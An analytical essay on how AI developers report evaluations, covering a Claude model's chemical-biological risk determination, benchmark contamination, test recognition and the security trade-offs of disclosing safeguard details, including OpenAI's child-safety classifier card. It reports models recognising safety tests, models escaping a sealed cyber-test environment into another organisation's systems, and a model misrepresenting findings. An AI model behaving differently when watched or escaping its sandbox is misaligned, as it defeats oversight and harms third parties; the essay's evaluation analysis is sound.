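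Such results would also show whether a model is consistent. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks and one that fails a different 30% each time both score 70%, but the first is easier to use safely.

### Limits, conflicts of interest and the 2025 reports

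Evaluators should state what a test can't show. The most common limit today is probably saturation, when the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. A reader who doesn't know that a test is saturated may take two similar scores as evidence that progress has stopped.

ISED also calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, since otherwise readers may give a company's own test the weight of an independent one. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, but it asks for the developer's role in any test created jointly with others. It also asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since a team with only a few days may miss problems.

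Reed and colleagues examined the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. The best-documented single evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

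All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, although they invited the companies to object before settling the scores. The reports are also well over a year old, and the researchers thought reporting was improving. Still, their list of what every report lacked is useful. It includes sample questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

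### From one test to a conclusion

The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is considerably better on some of these points. Anthropic uses it to consider whether the model has reached a threshold called CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

One of the automated tests came from Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an experiment that isn't described to it. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic calls the test an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people at the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

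The human participants had a time limit of two to three hours. The model made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Anthropic's two benchmarks were the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human score. On average, the model beat the 75th percentile in both prediction and design, and the 90th in prediction. One of its prediction attempts beat every human participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labor market on this kind of task.

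It nevertheless judged that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because of red teaming, in which experts probed whether the model could help with a catastrophic attack. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Reviewers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, and that it reassured users about real obstacles and sometimes misrepresented published findings.

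Another exercise produced contrary evidence. Teams used the model to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This result is uncomfortably close to the substitution that CB-2 describes, although the teams only wrote plans and the specialists still did modestly better.

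| Step | What Anthropic reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | What the task involves and why it is relevant | Whether the reasoning is convincing, but not the sequences, which are unpublished |
| Model and effort | Version, time, tokens and number of attempts | Whether the comparison with people seems fair, but not the runs themselves |
| Grading | Dyno used the same rubric for people and models | Very little, and Dyno is Anthropic's partner on the test |
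| Result | Charts of averages and individual attempts | Whether the averages passed the benchmarks, but not the attempts below the human median, which the charts leave out |
| Expert ratings | The scale and the individual ratings | How far the experts disagreed, but not their conversations with the model |
| Conclusion | The weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying | Whether they fit the reported evidence, but not whether Anthropic weighed them correctly |

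The early steps are therefore fairly open to criticism, but the last one rests on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic set numerical benchmarks for the RNA test but does not say what combination of results would have put the model over CB-2. The experts also generally used an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. It had already called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

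An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but is more critical of the process. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and they object that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its evidence on chemical and biological risks. They also suspect that the RNA test understates the model's ability, because one million tokens cost about $50 while a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour.

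A second version of the test gives their suspicion some support. Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight attempts by an earlier model, and its results improved on every measure. Because Anthropic added the extra resources and the old reports at the same time, readers can't tell which helped.

### Whether all this detail makes reports too long

Covering every item for every test would lengthen system cards that are already hard to read in full, but many items need little space. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Their reporting template is three pages long.

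A report can open with a plain summary and put the technical details in an annex. A business customer could read two pages on what the developer concluded and how sure it is, while a statistician could go straight to the settings and question-by-question results. The annex should be part of the same document. McCaslin and colleagues give reports no credit for facts that appear only in other documents, because readers tend to miss them.

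One weakness of summaries is that the developer chooses what goes in them. In the four-page summary that opens its September card, Anthropic gives the CB-2 conclusion and admits some uncertainty, but leaves out the model's performance on the RNA test and the fact that the experts used an earlier version. Someone who reads only the summary learns the conclusion but not the best reasons to doubt it. A good summary would include the strongest evidence against its conclusion and the page where readers can find it.

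## Why developers withhold test questions

Developers keep test questions secret for two reasons. If a test is published, later models may train on it, and their scores then become a poor guide to how they would handle new problems. Some biological, chemical and cyber tests also contain answers that could help someone do harm. The first reason no longer applies once a developer stops using the test, but instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous.

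### How a published test gets into training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter a model's training data is through a web crawler, which collects them from the public sites where authors often post them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other ways: people reproduce the questions in blog posts and solution write-ups, fine-tuning datasets include similar material, and some developers deliberately train on test questions to get a better score. Developers can also have a model generate variants of published questions and train on those. For this reason, ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

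Experiments have produced conflicting results on what a model gains from this exposure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem competition math test. Ten copies made little difference, but scores rose sharply at about 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the text without learning the mathematics.

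In other experiments, the gains survived rewording. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 coding tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that a model could not work out, then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points on reworded or restructured versions. The design isolates the effect of exposure well, but the figures are a poor guide to its size on ordinary tests, because real test questions do not depend on arbitrary facts and the training repeated each fact many times. Model size may explain part of the disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues, whose largest model had 344 million parameters, while Singh's smallest had 7 billion.

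### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding ability for about a year and a half. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must fix the bug without seeing the automated tests that grade its code. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty problems and contamination as the reasons.

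OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the grading tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

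The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test had little left to measure.

Contamination made this worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to other models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems,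 and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered or how much that raised its score. The case also doesn't show that secrecy would have prevented the problem. The bug reports, fixes and release notes were on the public web before anyone made a test out of them, so models would probably have trained on them even if OpenAI had never published its list of 500.

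OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement. The same questioning revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, OpenAI favors tests that experts write privately, though these cost more.

### Marker strings and filters

A marker string, or canary string, is a distinctive code that authors put in their test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, parts of which ended up in GPT-4's training data, popularized the idea in 2022. It works only if people copy the marker along with the questions and developers filter for it. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the practice has not spread.

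*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench marker. This doesn't prove that they trained on the test, because the marker also appears in articles about evaluations. Google looks for the text of known test questions rather than for the marker. The post argues that this misses tests Google hasn't thought of, as well as transcripts of models working through the problems. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that Google's method should catch such transcripts, and copied questions, with or without the marker. The method would still miss tests Google doesn't know about, and the commenter would personally use both methods.

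Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it removed exact matches, close matches and documents with markers from the training data. But it later found reworded questions from AIME, a math competition, in that data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one transcript, the model's reasoning led to the wrong fraction, but it then wrote down the correct final answer, 237. Few developers are this candid, and none of the 13 in the 2025 transparency index adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests.

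In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's public training data for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a basic programming test, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a harder one. When they ran several developers' published filters on these passages, the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces passages and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

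*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports more reassuring figures. When AI models rewrote web pages as training data, at most 0.057% of the resulting documents shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. This kind of check misses paraphrases, so it mainly rules out widespread direct copying.

### Held-out questions

A test's author can also publish some of the questions and keep the rest. Suppose an author splits 400 questions at random into two halves and publishes one of them. A later model solves 180 of the 200 published questions (90%) and 150 of the 200 held-out questions (75%). The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is:

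√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) = √0.0013875 ≈ 0.037

The gap of 0.15 is therefore about four standard errors. If publication had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. Because the questions were split at random, nobody chose the easier ones for publication. By far the most likely explanation is that the model trained on the published questions, or that its developer tuned it to do well on them. We can't tell from this result whether anyone did this on purpose. The held-out score of 75% is the better estimate of the model's ability, and a report that gave only the 90% score would mislead readers.

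With 200 questions in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points. Detecting a three-point gap would take about 1,200 questions in each half, so many tests are too small to reveal an effect like the smallest one Singh measured.

Several researchers have checked for contamination by comparing models' scores on public and private questions. *NitiBench+* (2026) describes a case in which researchers wrote a private equivalent of a public arithmetic test, and several families of models did up to 13% worse on it. *NitiBench+* is itself a test of Thai law, with a published part, a held-out part and a reserve of 672 questions to use if the held-out part leaks. It treats a model as contaminated if the model does much better on the published part than on the held-out part.

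A small gap between scores on public and withheld questions is much weaker evidence that a model is clean. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the withheld half. Comparing the halves would have shown no gap, although both scores had risen by about 20 points. At a contamination rate based on real training data, scores on the withheld half were still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. The effect varied by test, and training on reworded puzzles barely raised scores on one of the other tests. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that developers also report results from a second test of the same ability. If the score rises on only one of the tests, the gain may come more from learning that test than from improving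 at the skill.

### New questions and outside testers

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways that an answer can reach a model, and a held-out set blocks only one of them:

| What reaches the model | Example | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A crawler copies the test file | Holding questions out |
| The source of the question | The author took a medical question from a published case report | Questions that combine several sources |
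| The outcome | The event in a forecasting question has already happened | Questions about events after the training data ends |
| The pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution online | Isolating the test and reading transcripts |

These categories are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. Two outside reviewers who applied the scheme to published documents often disagreed, mainly about when a category was relevant. The scheme still helps explain the trouble with SWE-bench Verified, much of which came from the public sources behind its questions.

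Regularly replacing the questions prevents models from training on the exact test. But if an author keeps writing in the same style, the test may measure whether a model knows the style. New questions can also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's. Some authors save work by generating questions automatically. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, can produce a new hidden set from a new secret key, though every version comes from the same generators.

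An independent tester can keep the questions away from the developer's staff. ISED thinks government institutes are well suited to this, and *MedPhysBench* runs its hidden test for developers on request. But a tester who lacks a copy of the model has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the company not to keep them. The tester's rules matter too. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, which found that companies had tested dozens of private versions and published the best result.

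Agents with tools make testing harder because they can look for the answer during the test. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. Isolation can fail, however. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cyber test escaped their sealed environment and broke into another organization's systems. Accounts differ on whether the escape led them to an answer key. Because isolation and its failures depend on the particular run, Angulo and colleagues want developers to report the precautions with each score.

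### Whether publication helps models recognize tests

Publishing a safety test might also teach models what safety tests look like. A model that recognizes one could behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) contains some of the most direct evidence. Meta searched the model's written reasoning for suspicion that it was being tested. On average, it found suspicion in 17.6% of samples on public tests, but only 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly.

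This striking contrast rests on only six public tests and three internal ones. Two of the public tests are versions of DeceptionBench, with rates of about 36% each, and without them the public average falls to 8.6%. Meta also notes that its internal tests may simply have seemed more realistic. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of publishing a test's description from that of publishing its questions, so it can't show which a developer should withhold.

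Meta's evidence that suspicion changes behavior is weaker still. Samples where the model voiced suspicion had significantly different results on three tests. On one, which asked about missing images, the model made up an answer in 14% of those samples and 32% of the others. This difference could appear even if suspicion had no effect on behavior, because obvious traps are easier to both recognize and avoid. Meta calls the analysis preliminary and found no sign that suspicion affected its tests of dangerous capabilities.

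Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied the internal activity of six open models. In every model, it found a signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary user requests, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed a test. The signal might partly reflect differences in topic and style, and the study doesn't show that the models act on it. Still, the results mean that Meta's percentages may miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

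The evidence that published descriptions help models recognize tests is suggestive at best. A convincing experiment would train two otherwise identical models, show the descriptions to only one, and compare their behavior. Until someone runs one, the risk is a reasonable argument for keeping exact scenarios private, but not for hiding a test's purpose and method, which readers need to interpret the results.

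### Tests with dangerous answers

A test of whether a model could help build a weapon may need an answer key that would itself help someone build one. ISED says evaluators can't safely publish such material, though they may share it with carefully vetted people who need it. It suggests that they instead publish an account of how they made and checked the test, some metadata, and possibly synthetic examples. (Tests of safeguards raise a separate problem, because the prompts that worked may be as sensitive as the answers.)

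The metadata and the account of the checking would not help an attacker much. The metadata could include the number of questions, their subjects, format and language, and when they were written. The account of the checking should cover the writers' and reviewers' qualifications, how often independent experts agreed on the answers, and what happened when they disagreed.

A developer can add a harmless sample question to its report. For a test on finding mistakes in dangerous laboratory work, the sample could be a question about a failed experiment with baker's yeast, with the full grading rules. Readers could then judge how hard the question is and how strict the grading is. They would still have to trust that the secret questions are similar, and a developer will be tempted to publish a sample that is better than the secret questions. One solution would be to have an outside expert pick a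 secret question at random and write a harmless equivalent.

Developers should also state which reason for secrecy applies to each test. For example, a developer may withhold textbook biology questions to prevent contamination, and could publish them in a year or two. Describing those questions as dangerous would make the secrecy look permanent.

### Finding mistakes in a secret test

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find faulty questions or wrong answers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much such errors can affect scores. On the airline section of a public customer service test, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected faulty tasks and grading errors, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%, revealing a ten-point difference that the errors had hidden. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it sent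 its corrections to the test's developers, and anyone with the original questions can check them.

Public grading software allows the same kind of scrutiny. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program marked only about 70% of a math test's reference solutions correct, and they worked with the program's developers to fix it. An AI developer can usually publish its grading code even when it keeps the questions secret.

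Releasing a random half of the questions solves part of the problem. If outsiders find faults in 20 of 200 published questions, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 15%, and readers can expect a similar rate in the hidden half. This estimate holds only if the split is random, and it doesn't show the developer which hidden questions are faulty. If the developer corrected only the published half, scores on it would probably rise, and the gap between the halves could look like contamination. The developer therefore has to give both halves the same review.

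Outside experts could review the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement, but SWE-bench Verified shows that one round of review is not enough. Three engineers checked every problem before publication, and the later audit still found about 82 faulty ones. Epoch AI, which now labels the test "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, even though everything was public. OpenAI's figures imply a rate of at least 16%, though the two may have counted errors differently.

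OpenAI found many of the faults only when it looked closely at problems that a strong model kept failing. Reviewers of a secret test should therefore review it again after several models have taken it, and see the models' answers as well as the questions. They could start with the questions that the best models get wrong and those that only weaker models get right. This would take a lot of work, since six reviewers for each of 138 problems comes to 828 reviews.

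The public can eventually check a test in full if its answers aren't dangerous. *MedPhysBench* published a digital fingerprint of its 1,200 hidden questions, which would no longer match if anyone altered the set. If the questions are released after the test is retired, outsiders can confirm that they are the ones used for the earlier scores and look for mistakes. Developers can't release tests that contain dangerous answers, so a confidential review may be the only outside check those tests ever get.

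## Whether detail about safeguards and data sources helps attackers

Testing a safeguard often produces a list of inputs that defeated it. ISED advises evaluators not to publish anything about such tests that malicious users could exploit, and to consider what readers could infer from what they do publish. But a developer can report a good deal about a safeguard without publishing that list, and most of that information probably helps attackers very little.

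Anyone can send requests to a public chatbot and see which ones it refuses. A published detail therefore helps an attacker only if it reveals something that trial and error would not, or saves many attempts. The table applies this test to an imaginary filter that blocks dangerous biology questions.

| Detail in the report | What a checker learns | What an attacker gains beyond querying the model |
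|---|---|---|
| The filter exists | There is a protection to test | Almost nothing, since a blocked request reveals the filter |
| What it covers | Whether it matches the risks the developer describes | A little time, or more if the report names a gap |
| How often it errs | Whether it works, and how many legitimate users it blocks | An average chance of success, but not an input that succeeds |
| Its decision threshold | How the developer weighs missed harm against false alarms | Usually little, except for rules that count violations |
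| Inputs that defeated it | Whether the failures were serious and the repairs worked | A working attack, and perhaps clues to others after a repair |

Trial and error is risky for attackers because developers monitor accounts and ban people who keep trying. Publishing a fact may therefore reduce that risk, even if attackers could have discovered it themselves.

Error rates are more useful to attackers when the developer breaks them down by type of request. If the developer reports only that its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, an attacker learns that about one in 20 gets through, but not which ones. If it reports that the filter blocks 99% of one type and 70% of another, the attacker knows to concentrate on the second. Businesses that build on the model also need the breakdown, so that they can add their own protection where the filter is weak. As a compromise, the developer could publish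 the overall rate immediately and the breakdown once it has improved the filter for the weaker category.

Anthropic has published error rates for one of its misuse detectors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper explains how the method works but gives only an illustrative wording of the instruction Claude receives. An attacker learns that the detector misses some conversations, but not which ones. The figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both systems miss.

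A threshold is the score above which a filter blocks or flags an input. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asks the company to publish the threshold for its general moderation tool because businesses have to guess it. Keeping it secret probably inconveniences honest users more than attackers. The tool returns scores as well as verdicts, so a determined attacker could estimate the threshold. The threshold would also be of little use to someone who can't see the scores.

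Rules that count violations are different, because a user could stay just below a published limit. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will suspend access for 24 hours when someone tries to find child abuse material, and that repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes this policy but gives no figure for how many violations lead to closure. Leaving out the number seems sensible, since users can understand the consequences without it.

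A developer can also describe successful attacks without publishing the inputs. It might report that 12 testers spent 400 hours trying to get past the filter and found three ways to do it, two of which the developer has since blocked. Readers would learn how much effort the attacks took and that one weakness remains. Knowing about the remaining weakness might encourage attackers, but they would still have to find it.

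### The case against relying on secrecy

The main argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it. Its users still have to keep a key secret, but a stolen key is far easier to replace than the system itself. This idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, underlies the computer security community's long opposition to "security by obscurity", which means relying on hiding how a system works.

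The principle doesn't require a developer to publish everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding the design of a well-protected system may make it harder to attack. They object to relying mainly on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and, in the field's experience, leads to weaker systems. They note that security researchers generally favor graded disclosure, in which the developer is told about a flaw before the public.

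Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model part of this argument mathematically. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them, which usually pays better. Examining a closed system takes effort or involves legal risk, but examining an open one does not.

Suppose examining a closed system costs the equivalent of $10,000. If a well-meaning hacker expects to gain $2,000 from the search and a malicious one expects $50,000, only the malicious hacker will bother. The closed system attracts fewer hackers, but a larger share of them are malicious. Park and Park prove that if a fifth of all hackers are malicious, they will make more than a fifth of the discoveries in closed systems and less than a fifth in open ones, weighting each discovery by the system's value.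 This holds in equilibrium, when no hacker would do better by switching.

A closed system could still be safer if nobody examined it, but the chance of that shrinks quickly as the number of hackers grows. If an average of five people from a large pool examine a system, the chance that nobody does is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. With enough hackers, and under conditions that Park and Park consider realistic, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one. Popular chatbots are unlikely to go unexamined, so this part of the model fits them well.

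Other parts of the model fit less well. Park and Park's definition of openness includes encouraging researchers, paying them and promising not to sue them, so their result covers much more than publishing a report. A developer could do all these things through a vulnerability disclosure policy while saying little in its system card. The model also ends when somebody finds a flaw. In it, a discovery by a well-meaning hacker counts as a gain for security because a repair can follow, but that assumption is weaker for AI safeguards.

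### Why AI safeguards may be different

A software vendor can often remove a bug completely, which stops the attack that relied on it. Safeguards that learn from examples are statistical, so they will get some inputs wrong. A developer can retrain a filter on the inputs that defeated it, but others will still get through, and some may resemble the old ones. A published failure may therefore remain useful to attackers even after the filter is retrained. Kerckhoffs's distinction between system and key is also hard to apply, because a filter's weak points are part of the system and the developer can't simply replace them as it could a key.

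Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer two questions for weighing such cases: whether attackers would have obtained the published knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of its GPT-2 language model, when both the company and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security.

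They ask the same questions about defenders, and also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, since vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems that could not be fully fixed cheaply, because building owners would have had to replace the systems.

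Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock case. They mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People rely on voices to recognize each other, and no software patch can change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories.

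Under their framework, the case for disclosing details about safeguards is mixed. The developer of a hosted model can update a filter for all users at once, which favors disclosure, but can't write a complete fix, which favors secrecy. If people can download a model's weights, the developer can't repair the copies they already have, so a published weakness would last longer. However, attackers could also study those copies without help from a report.

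The strongest reason to withhold inputs that got past a filter is that the developer already has them. Publishing them wouldn't help it repair the filter unless outsiders responded with better ideas. Other developers and researchers could benefit from the inputs, but they could receive them privately. The case for publishing error rates is stronger, because customers and the public can't judge a safeguard without them.

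Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against making detection systems freely available, since attackers can use them to learn how to avoid detection. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) similarly argues that under Kerckhoffs's principle, attackers may probe a system freely while the system can't probe them. Limiting who can query a detector removes some of that advantage, and the developer can still publish how well the detector works.

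Park and Park defend openness without citing Shevlane and Dafoe, so their paper isn't a direct reply. They note that since 2020, AI tools have made software flaws easier to find, and that the people who repair them can't keep up. They expect this to strengthen the case for openness, because well-meaning hackers may lose interest if nobody fixes what they report, while malicious ones may find flaws easier to exploit. But the same tools could help an unskilled attacker turn a vague hint into a working attack, which would be a reason to publish fewer hints.

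There is very little direct evidence on any of this. Park and Park know of no earlier rigorous study, empirical or theoretical, of the security community's arguments against obscurity. One difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to an open system if its owner had kept it closed. There also seems to be no published measurement of whether AI system cards lead to more or fewer successful attacks.

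A developer could measure part of the effect fairly cheaply by giving half of its red-teamers the full system card and the other half a version without the safeguard details, then comparing how quickly each group succeeded. This would measure how much the details help attackers, but not the benefits of public scrutiny. Until somebody does this, both the developers that withhold error rates for security reasons and the people who want them published are relying on plausible arguments.

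### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

The best recent example is the model card OpenAI (2026) published on November 16 for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. New images have no stored fingerprint, so platforms need classifiers to estimate whether they show abuse.

Companies that make such classifiers had been unusually secretive. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and complained that buyers often couldn't find out even what kind of data a tool was trained on. They suggest that no company wanted to publish imperfect figures before its competitors did. In their experience, organizations routinely give up on child-safety tools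 because they can't tell how well the tools work. Discussions of secrecy tend to overlook the protection that is lost when this happens.

François and colleagues also considered the objection that publishing weaknesses would help offenders. They answered that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several protections so that a single failure doesn't let offenders through. This is a good argument against relying on a secret classifier alone, and it shows why some details are valuable, though not that every detail is safe to publish. Two tools that each miss 10% of abuse images will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same images. A platform can choose tools that compensate for each other only if it knows where each one is weak.

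OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier covers the classifier's architecture, intended uses and definitions, and gives basic information about its data. It also includes results for photographs and AI-generated images, broken down by age, race and sex. According to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free online safety tools, this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST notes that OpenAI disclosed weaker results for the youngest children and for some demographic groups. OpenAI also disclosed that it had not tested the classifier on video.

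OpenAI withheld the images and limited the classifier to approved organizations, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI used access-controlled material from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC, which runs the US reporting system.

Because of this restriction, offenders can't freely test the classifier as they could a public chatbot, so they learn more from the card's published error rates than they could easily find out on their own. But they also can't use the classifier to find out which images it would miss. Platforms can also choose their own thresholds and add other protections, which the card doesn't reveal.

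Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card because platforms can use it to set thresholds and plan human review, and researchers can see what needs improvement. They also drew attention to the fact that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

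This figure could also help an offender the most, because it shows which victims' images are more likely to escape detection. But the help is limited. If results for different images were independent, someone who uploaded five images from the group with the lowest detection rate would still have a 99% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.387⁵). The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar images.

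Without the figure, platforms would not know that they were protecting some children less well, and OpenAI would face less pressure to fix the problem. Other classifiers may have the same gap, but nobody outside the companies can check. Publishing the figure was probably right, provided that OpenAI now works to reduce the gap.

The people praising the card are not neutral. François, ROOST's founding president, and Mitchell, who helped devise model cards, contributed to both articles calling for more transparency in child safety. ROOST's review tool supported OpenAI's classifier from its launch. They had good reason to praise the card, but they also used its figures to criticize the classifier's performance, which they could not have done otherwise.

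### What an error rate means in practice

An error rate can mislead readers who don't know how common the illegal images are. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are illegal. Its classifier catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

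A classifier's recall is the share of illegal images it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. This classifier has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 8%, even though it handles 99.9% of lawful images correctly. If the platform banned users automatically, most of the bans would be mistakes. It needs enough people to review all of the roughly 1,090 flagged images, although only about 90 are illegal.

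The same classifier would look much better if illegal images were more common:

| Illegal images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

A developer that tested the classifier on a collection with many illegal images could therefore report a high precision that no ordinary platform would achieve. ROOST says that OpenAI explains in its card why precision can be very different on real traffic. Readers need the recall, the false-positive rate and the proportion of illegal images in the test. With these figures, a platform can estimate the precision for its own traffic. Publishing the false-positive rate poses almost no security risk, because it describes what happens to lawful images.

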